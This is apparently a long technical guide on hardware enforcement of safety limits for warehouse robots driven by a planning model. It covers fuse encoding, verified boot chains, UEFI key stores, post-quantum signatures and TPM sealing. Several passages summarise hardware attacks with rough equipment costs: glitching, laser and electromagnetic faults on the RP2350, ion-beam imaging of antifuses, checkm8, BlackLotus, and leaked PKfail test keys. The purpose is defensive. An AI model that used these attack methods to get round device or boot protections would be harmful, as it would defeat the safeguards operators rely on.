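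Owners of OnePlus phones encountered this kind of protection in January 2026. Android Authority reported that recent updates for the OnePlus 13 and 15 permanently blocked downgrades and most methods of reviving a dead phone (*New OnePlus updates can permanently lock your phone's software future*, 2026). Installing the update reportedly burns a fuse, and only new hardware can reverse this (Ubergizmo, 2026). Some owners who installed older software anyway were left with phones that no longer worked (Android Authority, *Here's why OnePlus bricked your phone when you tried downgrading it*, 2026).

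OnePlus gave a milder account in a statement that 9to5Google reproduced. The company said it had "temporarily paused" downgrades for security reasons and would restore them in its next routine update. It did not mention fuses. If the reports of a fuse are correct, OnePlus can't reverse the burn, but it could reissue older software under a new version number. A warehouse technician who restores a robot from an old backup may likewise find that it won't start.

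### Five attacks on one chip

Soon after the RP2350's launch, Raspberry Pi offered $10,000 to the first person to retrieve a secret from the chip's OTP memory within a month. Nobody did, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of 2024. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*, published in January 2025, reports four valid entries, each awarded the full $20,000. Hextree, a team the company had commissioned to test the chip, found a fifth attack. All five attacks required physical access to the chip.

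Keysight's *Security Highlight* explains that the secret was a 128-bit number in a specified row, protected by secure boot and a read lock. The chip also had glitch detectors, which halt it when they sense a disturbance in the supply voltage, and a coprocessor that double-checks important steps in the start-up code. Two papers at WOOT 2025, a conference on attack research, describe the results. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) covers all five attacks, and the antifuse paper by Zonenberg and colleagues covers the imaging in detail.

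| Type of attack | Guarantee that failed | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupting the OTP memory's power | The chip starts with the security settings in its antifuses | During the interruption the memory kept returning the last value it had read |
| Disturbing the chip's supply voltage | Only signed software can choose where execution starts after a reboot | One part of the boot code relied on another to have checked the request |
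| Laser pulse | The signature check covers the program that will run | A single fault made the chip check a different piece of data |
| Electromagnetic pulses | The chip locks protected pages before it starts the USB loader | Two faults together prevented the lock from taking effect |
| Imaging with an ion beam | Only the chip's own circuits can read the antifuses | A burned cell drains electric charge and an unburned one does not, so they differ in brightness |

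The imaging attack reads bits without using the chip's own read circuitry. It gives the bitwise OR of two neighbouring cells, so a pair looks dark if both cells are 0 and bright otherwise. The IOActive team read 2,048 pairs (4,096 bits) in about an hour, not counting preparation. The OR is often enough to recover a whole key, because it equals the key when every neighbouring cell is 0. This can happen because the RP2350 sets permissions page by page, so a designer may give a key its own page and leave the rest of the page blank.

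Before this result, manufacturers had called it virtually impossible to detect the state of an antifuse. Zonenberg and colleagues estimate that the older method, which cuts out and images a tiny slice for each bit, would cost more than half a million dollars for a 256-bit key. They estimate that their own attack would take one to two weeks of preparation on test chips and then one or two days per target, with machine time at about $200 an hour. They also propose storing each secret bit next to its opposite, so that every pair looks bright. This defence needs no new chip, but they expect someone will eventually learn to read the two cells separately.

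Unlike the robot's speed limit and the hash of its public key, the key that the microcontroller uses to approve movements for the motor controller is secret. If the whole fleet shares that key, a thief who destroys one robot's chip to extract it can forge approvals for all the others. Giving each robot its own key limits the damage to one robot.

None of the five attacks turned a burned bit back to 0, but the electromagnetic attack let Hextree both read and write pages that the chip's settings should have protected. An attacker with that access could burn the robot's 01111 to 11111 and double its top speed. With the reduction encoding, the attacker could only slow the robot down.

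The other three attacks made the chip misread its settings or skip a check when the stored value should have taken effect, without directly reading or changing the antifuses. The power attack also got past the eight copies of each critical switch, because the chip reads every copy through the same circuit, which returned the same wrong value for all of them. The robot's three copies in one row would have the same weakness. A better defence is to read the limit several times at unpredictable moments and stop the robot if the readings differ, though an attacker who can keep the memory's power off may make all the readings wrong in the same way.

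These attacks are also cheaper than imaging. Keysight estimates that the power attack needs well under $1,000 of equipment. One of the winners built his own laser system, and Keysight puts the cost of such systems at less than €1,000. It also warns that someone could package voltage attacks as small add-on chips, which typically sell for under $100. A customer who leases fifty robots and wants them to go faster could probably afford such an attack.

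### What new chips fixed

Raspberry Pi released a revised chip, the A4, in July 2025. According to its *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*, the company changed only the wiring layers that connect the chip's gates, which was enough to replace the boot code and the circuitry around the OTP memory. The revision blocks every attack in the table except imaging, for which the company recommends storing secrets in a different form.

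A chip already inside a product keeps its old boot code. Raspberry Pi withdrew its stock of the first version, A2. It still planned to use about 30,000 chips of an intermediate version, A3, in its own boards, though A3 has only some of the fixes. Buyers can find the version on top of the chip, so the warehouse company should specify A4 in its orders and check deliveries.

Plin has since broken the A4 with a laser. The OTP switch that disables debugging has eight copies, but a single ordinary register can override it while the chip is running. Plin set two bits in that register and recovered a 128-bit test secret without changing the OTP memory. The permanent lock on the secret's page allowed trusted software to read it. The chip's own program applied a stricter lock at every start, but the chip has a rescue mode that stops before this program runs, leaving the stricter lock unapplied. The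 attack required about $250,000 of equipment and destructive preparation of the chip, so the threat comes from well-funded laboratories, not from customers with little time.

The same weakness could affect the robot if the microcontroller copies the limit from OTP memory to a register at start-up and then relies on the copy. Plin's laser cleared bits at points across a 53 by 25 micrometre area but set them at only two. This result comes from one register on one chip, so it may not be typical. If it is, the working copy should be in plain binary, where losing a 1 lowers the limit, even though the fuses hold the reduction. Wherever possible, the designers should burn in the strictest lock they will ever need rather than leave it to software that runs later.

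### When the boot code itself is wrong

The best-known flaw in read-only start-up code is in Apple's phones. In September 2019 a programmer known as axi0mX published checkm8, which exploits a memory error in the first code the processor runs. A CERT Coordination Center advisory by Hatleback, Dormann and Manion lists the affected processors as the A5 to A11, used in iPhones from the 4S to the X. The Register's *Got a pre-A12 iPhone?* (2019) quotes axi0mX's claim that the exploit covers hundreds of millions of devices.

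No update could repair these phones. The advisory lists only one remedy that guarantees immunity, replacing the device with one that has a different processor. The A12 and A13 processors did not have the flaw, but Trail of Bits' *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019) noted that Apple was still selling the iPhone 8, which did. The flaw was in code that runs before any signature check, not in Apple's signing keys.

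The damage was limited because an attacker had to connect the phone to a computer during start-up, and a restart removed whatever the attacker had changed. Without the owner's passcode or fingerprint, the attacker also could not reach data protected by a separate security processor. The need for physical access is a weaker barrier for a robot on a warehouse floor, and someone who wants extra speed for one shift may not mind repeating the attack every morning.

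The robot's microcontroller needs only one way to start, and each additional boot mode adds code that nobody can patch. Checkm8 works only when the phone is in a special recovery mode. On the RP2350, the supply-voltage and electromagnetic attacks both went through the USB loader, and Plin's attack relied on the rescue mode. Muench and colleagues list the dangers of complicated boot paths among their lessons. RP2350 owners can burn switches that turn off the USB loader, but they can then no longer update the chip over USB. That loss is probably acceptable for a microcontroller whose only task is to reject commands above 1.5 m/s.

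## Setting up verified boot from the first instruction to the rules file

Secure boot, also called verified boot, starts with the boot ROM, a program that the factory builds into the gateway's chip and that the processor runs first when the power comes on. The hash that the company burned into the chip has no effect until the boot ROM reads it. Each program checks the next one before handing over control, and the last program checks the rules file. An attacker who gains control of any program in the chain can make it skip all later checks.

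### The chain, link by link

Suppose the gateway runs Linux and its disk holds a package with the loader (the first replaceable program), a version number, the safety team's public key and a signature. The boot ROM copies the package into memory inside the chip, hashes the public key and compares the result with the 32 bytes in the fuses. If they match, it uses the key to verify the signature on the loader and version number, and compares the version with the fuse counter. The ROM copies the package before checking it because someone could otherwise change the disk after the check and before the loader runs.

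Car makers use the same arrangement. According to Medam and Bruce's *Automotive HSMs* (2026), the boot ROM in many car controllers passes the cryptographic work to an HSM on the same chip. The firmware usually stays unencrypted, since the purpose is to keep altered code from running.

The loader switches on the gateway's main memory and starts the firmware, which sets up the disk and network and then starts the kernel, the core of the operating system. Using the burned key only for the loader is safer than signing all of these with it. The safety team can then put two other public keys into the signed software: a release key for the firmware and kernel, and a rules key for the rules file. If a thief copies the private half of either key, the team can replace that key by signing new software. The private half of the release key still needs strong protection, because its holder can sign a kernel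 that ignores the rules.

| What is checked | What the previous stage hashes | What it checks against | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM | Nothing | Nothing; it is the root of trust | Nobody can detect or repair a fault at start-up |
| Safety team's public key | The copy on the disk | The hash in the fuses | The chip halts before it runs any code from the disk |
| Loader | The loader and its version number | A signature by the safety team's key; the fuse counter | The boot ROM tries a second copy, then halts |
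| Firmware | The whole firmware file | A signature by the release key, which the loader contains | The loader tries a second copy, then starts recovery |
| Kernel | The kernel, its first small file system and its start-up options | A signature by the release key, which the firmware contains | The firmware tries the previous kernel, then starts recovery |
| Enforcement program | Each disk block, when the kernel reads it | A root hash in the signed start-up options | The read fails and the program does not run |
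| Rules file | The whole 4 KB | A signature by the rules key, which the enforcement program contains; the counter in the TPM | The enforcement program approves no movement |

After either of the last two failures, the robot stays still only if the motor controller brakes when it receives no approved command. The rules file also contains the digest of the planning model's weights, so the chain can extend to the planner. At a reading speed of 2 GB per second, hashing a 20 GB weights file would add ten seconds to start-up.

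### Chains that stop at the kernel

Many installations check much less than this. *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot*, a July 2026 report by the Slovak security company ESET, describes the usual sequence on a Linux computer. The firmware checks a small program called a shim, the shim checks the GRUB 2 bootloader, and GRUB 2 checks the kernel. This sequence doesn't check the programs that the kernel then starts. An administrator could replace the robot's enforcement program and restart the gateway, and every signature would still verify. Bartock and colleagues recommend a chain that runs from an immutable hardware module to the applications.

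Verified boot often has a gap even before the first application starts. Many Linux distributions sign the kernel but not the small file system it loads first or the options it receives, and altering either can change what the kernel starts. Engineers can close this gap by packing all three into one signed file, as in the table.

The kernel feature dm-verity extends the check to a whole read-only disk partition. The build computer divides the partition into 4 KB blocks and computes a 32-byte hash of each. It packs these hashes into new 4 KB blocks, 128 to a block, hashes those blocks, and repeats this until one block is left. The hash of that last block is the root hash. A 1 GB partition has 262,144 data blocks, which need 2,048 blocks of hashes, then 16, then 1. The hashes take up about 8 MB. When the kernel reads a data block, it hashes the block and checks the result against the stored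 hashes, level by level, up to the root hash. Any alteration produces a mismatch, and the read fails. Engineers can also set the machine to restart or halt on a mismatch.

Dm-verity requires a new root hash for every change. That suits the enforcement program and the rest of the operating system, which change together a few times a year, but not files that change one at a time. The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), another part of the Linux kernel, works on single files. It stores a signature beside each file and, in its appraisal mode, blocks access to a file whose signature does not verify. The designers must require signatures, because IMA can also accept a plain hash, which the kernel updates after an ordinary edit, so an administrator's change would pass.

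An IMA signature covers a file's contents but not its name, so an administrator could replace the current rules file with an old signed one. To catch this, the enforcement program also compares the file's version with the counter in the TPM. If the partition contains a signed copy of Python, an administrator can also type commands into it that were never in a file, so the gateway should have only the interpreters it needs. Neither dm-verity nor IMA detects changes to a program in memory after it has loaded. The later section on compromised hosts covers this problem.

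### Who controls the keys on an ordinary server

A company that buys standard servers as gateways usually gets UEFI Secure Boot. UEFI is the common standard for PC and server firmware. Secure Boot keeps its keys in four stores in rewritable memory. The table takes the usual owners from Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates*.

| Store | Contents | Who usually controls it | What that control permits |
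|---|---|---|---|
| Platform key (PK) | One key | The hardware manufacturer | Replacing the key exchange keys |
| Key exchange keys (KEK) | A few keys | Microsoft and the manufacturer | Changing the allowed and revoked lists |
| Allowed list (db) | Certificates and hashes | Microsoft and the manufacturer | Adding programs that may start |
| Revoked list (dbx) | Certificates and hashes | Microsoft | Blocking programs that the allowed list would accept |

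The firmware runs a program only if the allowed list covers it and the revoked list does not. The warehouse company owns the server but does not appear in the table. According to ESET, most manufacturers put two kinds of Microsoft certificate in the allowed list, one for Microsoft's own boot programs and one for third-party software such as Linux shims, recovery tools and disk encryption utilities. Any developer can submit a program to Microsoft for the third-party signature. A standard server will therefore start many programs that the warehouse company has never seen and that do not check the robot's speed.

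A server's owner can usually clear the platform key in the set-up menu and install their own keys. For the gateway, the best allowed list contains only the company's certificate. But network and graphics cards often carry small start-up programs with Microsoft's third-party signature, and the server may not start properly without them. The company can add the hashes of those programs to its list.

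### Signed programs with known flaws

A bootkit is malware that runs before the operating system and can switch off the operating system's defences. One bootkit, BlackLotus, had been on sale on hacking forums for $5,000 since at least October 2022, according to ESET's *BlackLotus UEFI bootkit myth confirmed* (2023). In *BlackLotus Malware Hijacks Windows Secure Boot Process*, Schneier (2023) quotes ESET's finding that BlackLotus was the first publicly known bootkit to run on fully patched Windows 11 computers with Secure Boot enabled.

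BlackLotus exploited a flaw in Windows' boot manager that Microsoft had already fixed. The National Security Agency's *BlackLotus Mitigation Guide* (2023) explains that the patches corrected the program but did not revoke the older versions. These still had valid signatures, so an attacker could supply a copy of one. Secure Boot correctly established who had signed the program, but users had relied on it to guarantee that the program was safe to run, which it could not do.

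Microsoft says that attackers can install BlackLotus only after gaining privileged or physical access to the computer, and that they use it mainly to stay on the machine and avoid detection. This makes the threat smaller for a company worried about outsiders. But the robot's designers included secure boot specifically to resist someone with administrator rights.

ESET found a larger version of the problem in February 2026. Microsoft had signed eleven old shims, some dating back to 2013, and never revoked them. They came from several Linux distributions and from products such as PC diagnostic tools. An attacker could use them on any computer whose allowed list contained Microsoft's 2011 third-party certificate, whatever operating system it ran. ESET says this included most UEFI-based systems. Microsoft revoked all eleven on 9 June 2026.

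Each shim uses its own certificates to approve further programs, from fewer than ten to almost a hundred. Later shims also read a list of minimum version numbers and reject anything older, but shims from before that feature don't read the list, so anyone who can choose which signed shim to start can bypass this check. Similarly, adding a new check to the robot's loader will achieve little while the boot ROM still accepts last year's loader, which lacks it.

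HD Moore, who runs the security company runZero, called the discovery "a solid rebuke of the entire secure boot model" in an interview reported in TechSpot's *Microsoft finally patched Secure Boot bypasses that were hiding in plain sight*. He objected that only Microsoft knows how many such signed programs exist. ESET is more hopeful because a public review has documented every new shim since 2017, but it concedes that nobody can reliably count the older ones. Moore's objection is persuasive for a server that accepts Microsoft's third-party certificate, but much less so for a gateway that has only the company's key, if the safety team keeps a record of everything it has signed.

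### A test key in finished products

In July 2024 the security company Binarly disclosed that manufacturers had shipped computers with test platform keys, a problem it called PKfail. A firmware supplier had created the keys as samples that its customers were supposed to replace, and some had "DO NOT TRUST" in their names. Binarly listed almost 900 affected models. Its *BrokenTrust* (2026) notes that the private half of one key had been publicly available on the code-sharing site GitHub for six months.

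Anyone who holds a platform key can install a new key exchange key and use it to add any program to the allowed list. On the affected machines, there was no longer any guarantee that only the manufacturer could authorise such changes, though every signature check still worked as designed. An owner who checked only whether Secure Boot was on would have seen nothing wrong.

The robot's developers could easily make the same mistake. During development they need a test key that every engineer can use, and they may burn its hash into the first fifty chips. If some of those chips end up in robots on the warehouse floor, any engineer who kept a copy of the test key can sign a loader that those robots will accept. The read-back check during provisioning should reject any chip whose hash does not match the production key.

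### Revocations that nobody switched on

Microsoft's response to BlackLotus took several years. The company added a new certificate for its boot programs in May 2023 and provided a way to revoke the old one in 2024, but installing the updates did not complete the revocation. Infobae's *Un software espía infectó equipos con Windows que tenían todas las actualizaciones* (2026) reports that in early 2026 the security company Kaspersky detected a new bootkit, BlackX, in attacks on diplomatic organisations in Central Asia. BlackX used the same flaw as BlackLotus, even though every victim had a fully updated version of Windows.

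Administrators had to activate the revocation by hand, so an up-to-date computer was not guaranteed to reject boot programs with a publicly known flaw. Kaspersky says the instructions were buried on Microsoft's website, and suspects the attackers knew how few organisations had followed them. The attackers, like the buyers of BlackLotus, already had administrator rights. Such malware can survive reinstalling the operating system if the boot partition is left unchanged, according to UA.News' *BlackX bootkit bypassed Secure Boot on fully updated Windows*.

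Microsoft made the step manual because a computer that revokes the old certificate before it has the new one may not start. The same mistake in an automatic update could disable a very large number of machines. At the time of Infobae's report, Microsoft had given no date for automatic revocation.

The revoked list is also short of space. ESET quotes engineers at the software company Red Hat, who say the response to an earlier flaw, BootHole, added three certificates and 150 hashes to the list in 2020. These took up 10 KB of the 32 KB that computers typically have for it, so three such events would almost fill it. Newer shims and Microsoft's boot manager therefore use minimum version numbers, because one number can block every older version, as the robot's fuse counter does.

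For the warehouse company, a revocation is finished only when every gateway has applied it. As with the fuse counter, a gateway's minimum version should rise only after the gateway has started with the replacement, but here the increase should be automatic. A gateway that was switched off in a storeroom will miss the change, so the company should withhold jobs from it until it has applied the revocation.

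### Certificates that expired and kept working

The keys behind Windows' Secure Boot date from 2011. Microsoft's *Refreshing the root of trust* (2026) says they were reaching the end of their planned life after more than 15 years of service. The key exchange certificate expired on 24 June 2026, the third-party certificate on 27 June, and the certificate for Windows' own boot programs on 19 October.

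Computers kept working after those dates because, as ESET explains, UEFI firmware ignores a certificate's expiry date when it verifies a program. Programs that the old certificates covered, including the boot programs that BlackX exploits, still start unless the revoked list blocks them. However, Microsoft can no longer sign anything new with the old keys. According to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), a computer without the 2023 replacement certificates still gets ordinary Windows updates but no new revocations or repairs to its boot programs.

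The replacement was still under way after the first deadlines. Windows Latest's *Microsoft* (2026) reports that Microsoft's notes to its 14 July 2026 update said it would keep installing the new certificates over the coming months. Home computers mostly receive them automatically. Companies have to plan the change themselves for servers and internet-connected devices, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices* (2026). A gateway could be either type of machine. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about the Secure Boot update process* (2025) describes the automatic updates as "an assist, not a guarantee" and leaves the responsibility with the customer.

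Expiry dates are therefore of little use for retiring old software, and a boot ROM usually has no trustworthy clock to check them against anyway. To stop last year's loader from working, the robot's designers have to raise the fuse counter.

### A signature scheme for fifteen years

Microsoft could replace its certificates because they were in rewritable memory, but the key hash in the gateway's fuses is permanent. Medam and Bruce describe the same problem in cars, which stay on the road for 10 to 20 years while their boot ROM and root keys often cannot change. If the company burns a key in 2026 and uses the robots for fifteen years, the key must still withstand attacks in 2041.

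Today's common signature schemes, RSA and elliptic curves, may not stay secure that long. A sufficiently large quantum computer could calculate the safety team's private key from the public key stored on every gateway's disk. Nobody has built such a machine, but in a November 2024 draft plan, NIST proposed disallowing both kinds of signature after 2035. The main difficulty is in the boot ROM, which contains the program that verifies signatures. If that program handles only elliptic curves, no update can add another scheme. The hash in the fuses is a smaller concern because quantum computers are much less help in attacking hash functions.

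Hash-based signatures are one of the two main kinds of replacement. They use a large set of one-time keys, each of which may sign only one file. A tree of hashes like the one in dm-verity joins the keys' public halves into a single root, which serves as the public key. Each signature consists of a one-time signature and the hashes that connect it to the root. In Leighton-Micali signatures (LMS), an older scheme of this kind, the signer has to record which one-time keys it has used, because signing two files with the same key can give an attacker enough information to forge a signature on a third. SLH-DSA, which NIST standardised in August 2024, needs no such record but produces much longer signatures.

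ML-DSA, a NIST standard from the same month, relies on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. It needs no record either. But its security depends on newer mathematics, while hash-based schemes depend only on the hash function that secure boot already uses.

| Scheme | Public key | Signature | Record of used keys | Number of signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
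| Elliptic curve (P-256) | 64 bytes | 64 bytes | None | No practical limit |
| LMS with a tree of height 10 | 56 bytes | 1,452 bytes | Essential | 1,024 |
| SLH-DSA (128s, small signatures) | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes | None | No practical limit |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 bytes | 3,309 bytes | None | No practical limit |

The fuses hold a 32-byte hash whatever the size of the public key. An 8 KB signature adds little to a loader of several hundred kilobytes, but an ML-DSA signature would nearly double the size of the 4 KB rules file.

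Keeping track of used keys is the harder problem. If the safety team restores its signing device from last month's backup, the device loses its record of the keys it used this month and may use them again. NIST's 2020 rules for LMS therefore require a hardware module that never exports the private key. A team that wants a spare module has to divide the one-time keys between two modules in advance.

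LMS nevertheless suits the burned key well. Signing four loaders a year for fifteen years takes only 60 signatures. Even if the team also signed a new rules file every week with the same key, it would use 840 of the 1,024. A team that doubts it can keep the record reliably should choose SLH-DSA. ML-DSA is a reasonable choice for the release key and the rules key, which the team can replace if someone finds a weakness. These choices all depend on what the boot ROM supports, so the company has to ask before it buys the chips.

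### Recovery, and what the robot does meanwhile

A gateway that halts when it detects an altered kernel has protected the speed limit, but somebody still has to get it working again. NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (SP 800-193, 2018) divide the task into three parts. Protection means allowing only authorised updates to alter the firmware and the settings it depends on. Detection means finding unauthorised changes that get through anyway. Recovery means restoring a sound copy from a place the attacker could not reach.

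The gateway could keep two complete copies of its software and update them alternately, so that a faulty update leaves the previous copy intact. But an administrator can damage both. The gateway should therefore also keep a small recovery system, with just enough software to fetch a new system, in memory that the loader locks against writing before it starts the firmware. The memory stays locked until the next restart, when the loader regains control.

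Recovery can conflict with protection against rollback. If the company raises the fuse counter without updating the recovery copy, the gateway will reject that copy as too old when someone needs it. Exempting the recovery copy from the counter would be worse, since an attacker could then bring back the old flaws by damaging the other two copies. The company therefore has to update the recovery copy each time before raising the counter.

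Windows computers have shown a similar conflict. Their firmware holds active keys, which it uses at every start, and default keys, which it restores after a reset. Microsoft's FAQ describes a computer that uses a boot manager signed with the 2023 certificate but whose default keys predate that certificate. Resetting the firmware removes the new certificate from the allowed list, and the computer will not start until someone restores the certificate from a USB stick.

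While the gateway recovers, the robot can stand still or continue in a restricted mode. Stopping is simple and easy to test. It is usually safe for a warehouse robot too, though the robot might stop in front of a fire exit or with a heavy pallet high on its forks. Stopping also lets an attacker halt the whole fleet by damaging one file on each gateway. A machine such as a drone cannot simply stop in mid-air, so it needs a safe mode.

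A safe mode adds another way to start the machine, and attackers have exploited such extra modes on phones and on the RP2350 microcontroller. An attacker can also trigger the safe mode at will by damaging a file. The safe mode must therefore forbid everything that the normal rules forbid. A mode that limits the robot to 0.3 m/s but drops the ban on reversing in the loading bay does not meet this requirement.

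This robot should stop by default and let a technician move it by hand control at 0.3 m/s. The planner should have no part in this mode. The program for this mode belongs in the microcontroller on the motor cable, since the gateway may have no working software. If the microcontroller can't tell whether the robot is in the loading bay, it should block reversing everywhere.

### A checklist for an auditor

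An auditor needs a spare gateway and robot for some of these checks, because several of them may leave the machine unable to start.

- Ask for a list of every program between the boot ROM and the rules file, with the key or hash that verifies each one. The chain ends at the first program that has neither.
- Change one byte in each of these programs and in the rules file, restarting the gateway after each change. Compare what happens with the documented response.
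- Install an older, validly signed loader, kernel and rules file, one at a time. The gateway should reject every version below the current minimum.
- Read the fuses. They should make signatures compulsory, disable the debug port, lock unused key slots and contain the hash of the production key.
- On a UEFI machine, read all four stores. Look for test names in the platform key, for Microsoft's third-party certificate in the allowed list and for missing entries in the revoked list. Check the default keys as well as the active ones.
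- For each private key, find out who can use it, where it is and how the company would replace it. For LMS keys, compare the record of used keys with the list of signed files.
- Pick the company's last revocation and count the gateways that have applied it. Ask whether any step was manual.
- Ask which signature schemes the boot ROM can verify, and compare the answer with the year in which the company plans to retire the robots.
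- Damage both normal copies of the software while the robot is carrying a test load. Record whether it brakes, how long recovery takes, and whether any movement in the meantime breaks a normal rule.

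## Storing, sealing and reporting constraints with a TPM

A trusted platform module (TPM) responds to commands but cannot block the machine's actions by itself. The gateway sends it a command to record a hash, raise a counter or sign a report, and the TPM either does so or returns an error. It has no connection to the motors and does not monitor what the processor runs, so an administrator who replaces the enforcement program bypasses the TPM as easily as the fuses. A TPM helps only when something outside it depends on its responses, such as a motor circuit that needs a key from it or a server that requires a signed report before assigning a job.

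The Trusted Computing Group is the industry body that defines these commands, and its specification page, *TPM 2.0 Library*, lists version 185, from March 2026, as the latest. The specification is a catalogue of functions, and separate documents define how to use it on PCs, mobile devices and embedded devices, so two chips labelled "TPM 2.0" can differ a good deal. *Errata for TCG Trusted Platform Module Library* (2026), which corrects the 2019 version, covers a countdown timer that goes slightly beyond answering commands. When the timer expires, it can restart the machine, but only if the maker of the circuit board has wired it up.

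### Measurement

Measured boot is a start-up process that records a hash of each stage without stopping any of them. Each program hashes the next one and sends the digest to the TPM before handing over control. The TPM adds the digest to a platform configuration register (PCR), which software can extend with new hashes but cannot set to a chosen value:

PCR_new = H(PCR_old || digest)

H is a hash function, and || means joining the two values end to end. With SHA-256, a common choice, the TPM hashes 64 bytes and keeps the 32-byte result. The register normally starts at zero when the machine restarts. One register can summarise any number of measurements.

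A toy rule with small numbers shows how this works. It is insecure, and no TPM uses it:

PCR_new = (10 × PCR_old + d) mod 97

Here d is the digest, and "mod 97" means the remainder after division by 97. Suppose the gateway measures the kernel package (digest 12), the enforcement program (45) and the rules file (30):

- 10 × 0 + 12 = 12, so the register holds 12.
- 10 × 12 + 45 = 165, so it holds 68.
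- 10 × 68 + 30 = 710, so it holds 31.

If someone edits the rules file and its digest becomes 31, the register ends at 32. If the first two measurements change places, it ends at 91.

The toy rule is insecure because an attacker can work backwards. Suppose an altered enforcement program has the digest 46, which brings the register to 69. The attacker can use simple arithmetic to find that a last digest of 20 would change the register from 69 to 31. With SHA-256, nobody knows a feasible way to find such a digest.

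A PCR's value depends on the order of the measurements, so programs that start in parallel can produce different values on two normal starts. A small program in the signed kernel package should therefore measure the enforcement program and the rules file, always in the same order. It should also avoid PCRs 16 and 23, which software on a PC can reset without a restart.

The TPM cannot check whether a digest matches the software that runs. If an attacker replaces the first program that measures software, the replacement can send the TPM the digests of approved software and then run something else. The gateway's boot ROM and signed loader prevent this, so measured boot works best with secure boot.

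### Storage

A TPM also has a small permanent memory divided into non-volatile indices, which are numbered areas with their own size, type and access rules. SEALSQ's *QVaultTPM 185 Datasheet* lists up to 50 KB of free memory, which endures 200,000 write cycles and keeps data for up to 15 years. Raising the rules version every week takes only 780 writes in 15 years, but the retention period leaves no margin if the company plans to run a robot for that long.

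Debian's manual page for a tool that creates TPM indices lists several types. An ordinary index accepts any new value. A counter index can only go up, and if someone deletes it and creates another, the new counter starts no lower than where the old one stopped. A bits index resembles a row of fuses because software can change a bit from 0 to 1 but not back.

The bits index suits the speed limit. As in the scheme with 31 fuses, each set bit lowers the limit by 0.1 m/s from 3.1 m/s, so 16 set bits mean 1.5 m/s. If nobody has written to the index, the TPM returns an error instead of zeros, and the enforcement program can respond by keeping the robot still. The copy in the microcontroller's fuses remains harder to alter, but the TPM's copy lets the enforcement program reject fast commands earlier and lets a server check the limit remotely.

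The creator of an index can also choose how it can be locked against writes. The WRITEDEFINE attribute allows a permanent lock, WRITE_STCLEAR allows a lock that lasts until the next restart, and GLOBALLOCK lets one command lock a group of indices.

The temporary lock is useful for protecting the counter that holds the rules version. At each start, the signed start-up program raises the counter to the version of the rules file that worked last time, then locks it. An administrator who takes over the gateway later that day can't make it reject every rules file by pushing the counter far ahead. The start-up program should confirm the lock by reading back the index's attributes, because the return code isn't reliable evidence. The Trusted Computing Group notes that a TPM may return either success or an error when someone without authorisation tries to lock an index that is already locked.

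| Setting | Speed limit | Oldest permitted rules version |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Bits | Counter |
| First value | 16 of 31 bits set (1.5 m/s) | 1 |
| Who can read it | Anyone | Anyone |
| Who can write to it | Anyone with a signed approval from one key holder | The start-up program |
| Write lock | None, so that the limit can fall later | Until the next restart (WRITE_STCLEAR) |
| Deletion | Needs a quorum's signature (POLICY_DELETE) | Needs a quorum's signature (POLICY_DELETE) |

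The counter can start above 1 if the TPM has held other counters. The company can store the difference in a permanently locked ordinary index.

### Who can still delete an index

Deleting an index also removes its write lock, so the rules for deletion matter as much as the rules for writing. An administrator who can delete the index and create another with the same number can write 3.1 m/s into the new one, even if the old lock was permanent.

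| Authorisation | Usual holder | Index that the owner created | Index that the platform created | Platform index with POLICY_DELETE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | The machine's administrator | Can delete | Cannot delete | Cannot delete |
| Lockout | The machine's administrator | Can delete by clearing the TPM | Cannot delete | Cannot delete |
| Platform | The firmware | Can delete | Can delete | Can delete only if the index's own policy also permits it |

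In the code of the Trusted Computing Group's *NV UndefineSpace* (2014), the ordinary deletion command returns an error for any index with POLICY_DELETE. It also returns an error if someone uses the owner's authorisation to delete an index that the platform created. A special command can delete an index with POLICY_DELETE, but according to *Class TPM2_NV_UndefineSpaceSpecial_REQUEST*, it requires both the platform's authorisation and the administrative role for the index itself. If nobody can satisfy the index's policy, nobody can delete it.

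The robot's two indices should therefore be platform indices with POLICY_DELETE. Firmware normally replaces the platform password with a random value before the kernel starts, so the company has to create the indices from its own signed firmware or ask the gateway's manufacturer to do so.

Clearing a TPM deletes all the owner's indices and makes the owner's sealed keys useless. On many machines this is easy. The sample output in Gentoo Wiki's *Trusted Platform Module* comes from a TPM with no owner password, no lockout password and no block on clearing. An auditor should check the same flags on the gateway. Clearing would leave the robot's platform indices in place but destroy the key described next, so an attacker could stop the robot by clearing the TPM.

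### Sealing the actuator key

Sealing means encrypting data so that the TPM releases it only when stated conditions hold. Suppose the microcontroller on the motor cable accepts a command only if it comes with a code that the gateway computes with a secret actuator key. The gateway's disk holds only a sealed copy of that key, which the TPM releases only if the PCR holds 31 in the toy arithmetic. If someone has changed the rules file, the PCR holds 32 and the TPM returns an error, so the gateway can't compute valid codes and the robot stays still. An administrator who removes the enforcement program's call to the TPM also loses access to the key.

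The TPM stores the conditions as a hash, called the policy digest, attached to the sealed key. To unseal the key, software starts a session and lists the conditions one by one. The TPM extends the session's digest for each condition, much as it extends a PCR. For a PCR condition, it mixes in a hash of the current register values, so wrong values produce a wrong digest. The TPM releases the key only if the session's final digest matches the policy digest.

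Like an attack, a routine update makes the TPM withhold the key, even if the gateway is uncompromised. When the safety team issues new rules, for example, the PCR changes from 31 to 32. A new kernel or enforcement program also changes the PCR. The gateway could reseal the key to the predicted value just before each update, but whoever controls the gateway at that moment could also seal it to any other value.

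A policy that accepts signed values avoids this:

1. The company seals the actuator key once, under a policy that names only the safety team's public key.
2. For each release, the team computes the expected PCR values and signs the policy digest that they produce.
3. At start-up, the gateway runs the PCR condition and gives the TPM the team's signature.
4. The TPM verifies that the signature covers the session's current digest, and then replaces this digest with one that depends only on the team's key.
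5. The new digest matches the one attached to the actuator key, and the TPM releases the key.

The TPM itself verifies the signature, so the team has to use a signature scheme that the TPM supports. The next section covers how several people can share control of the signing key.

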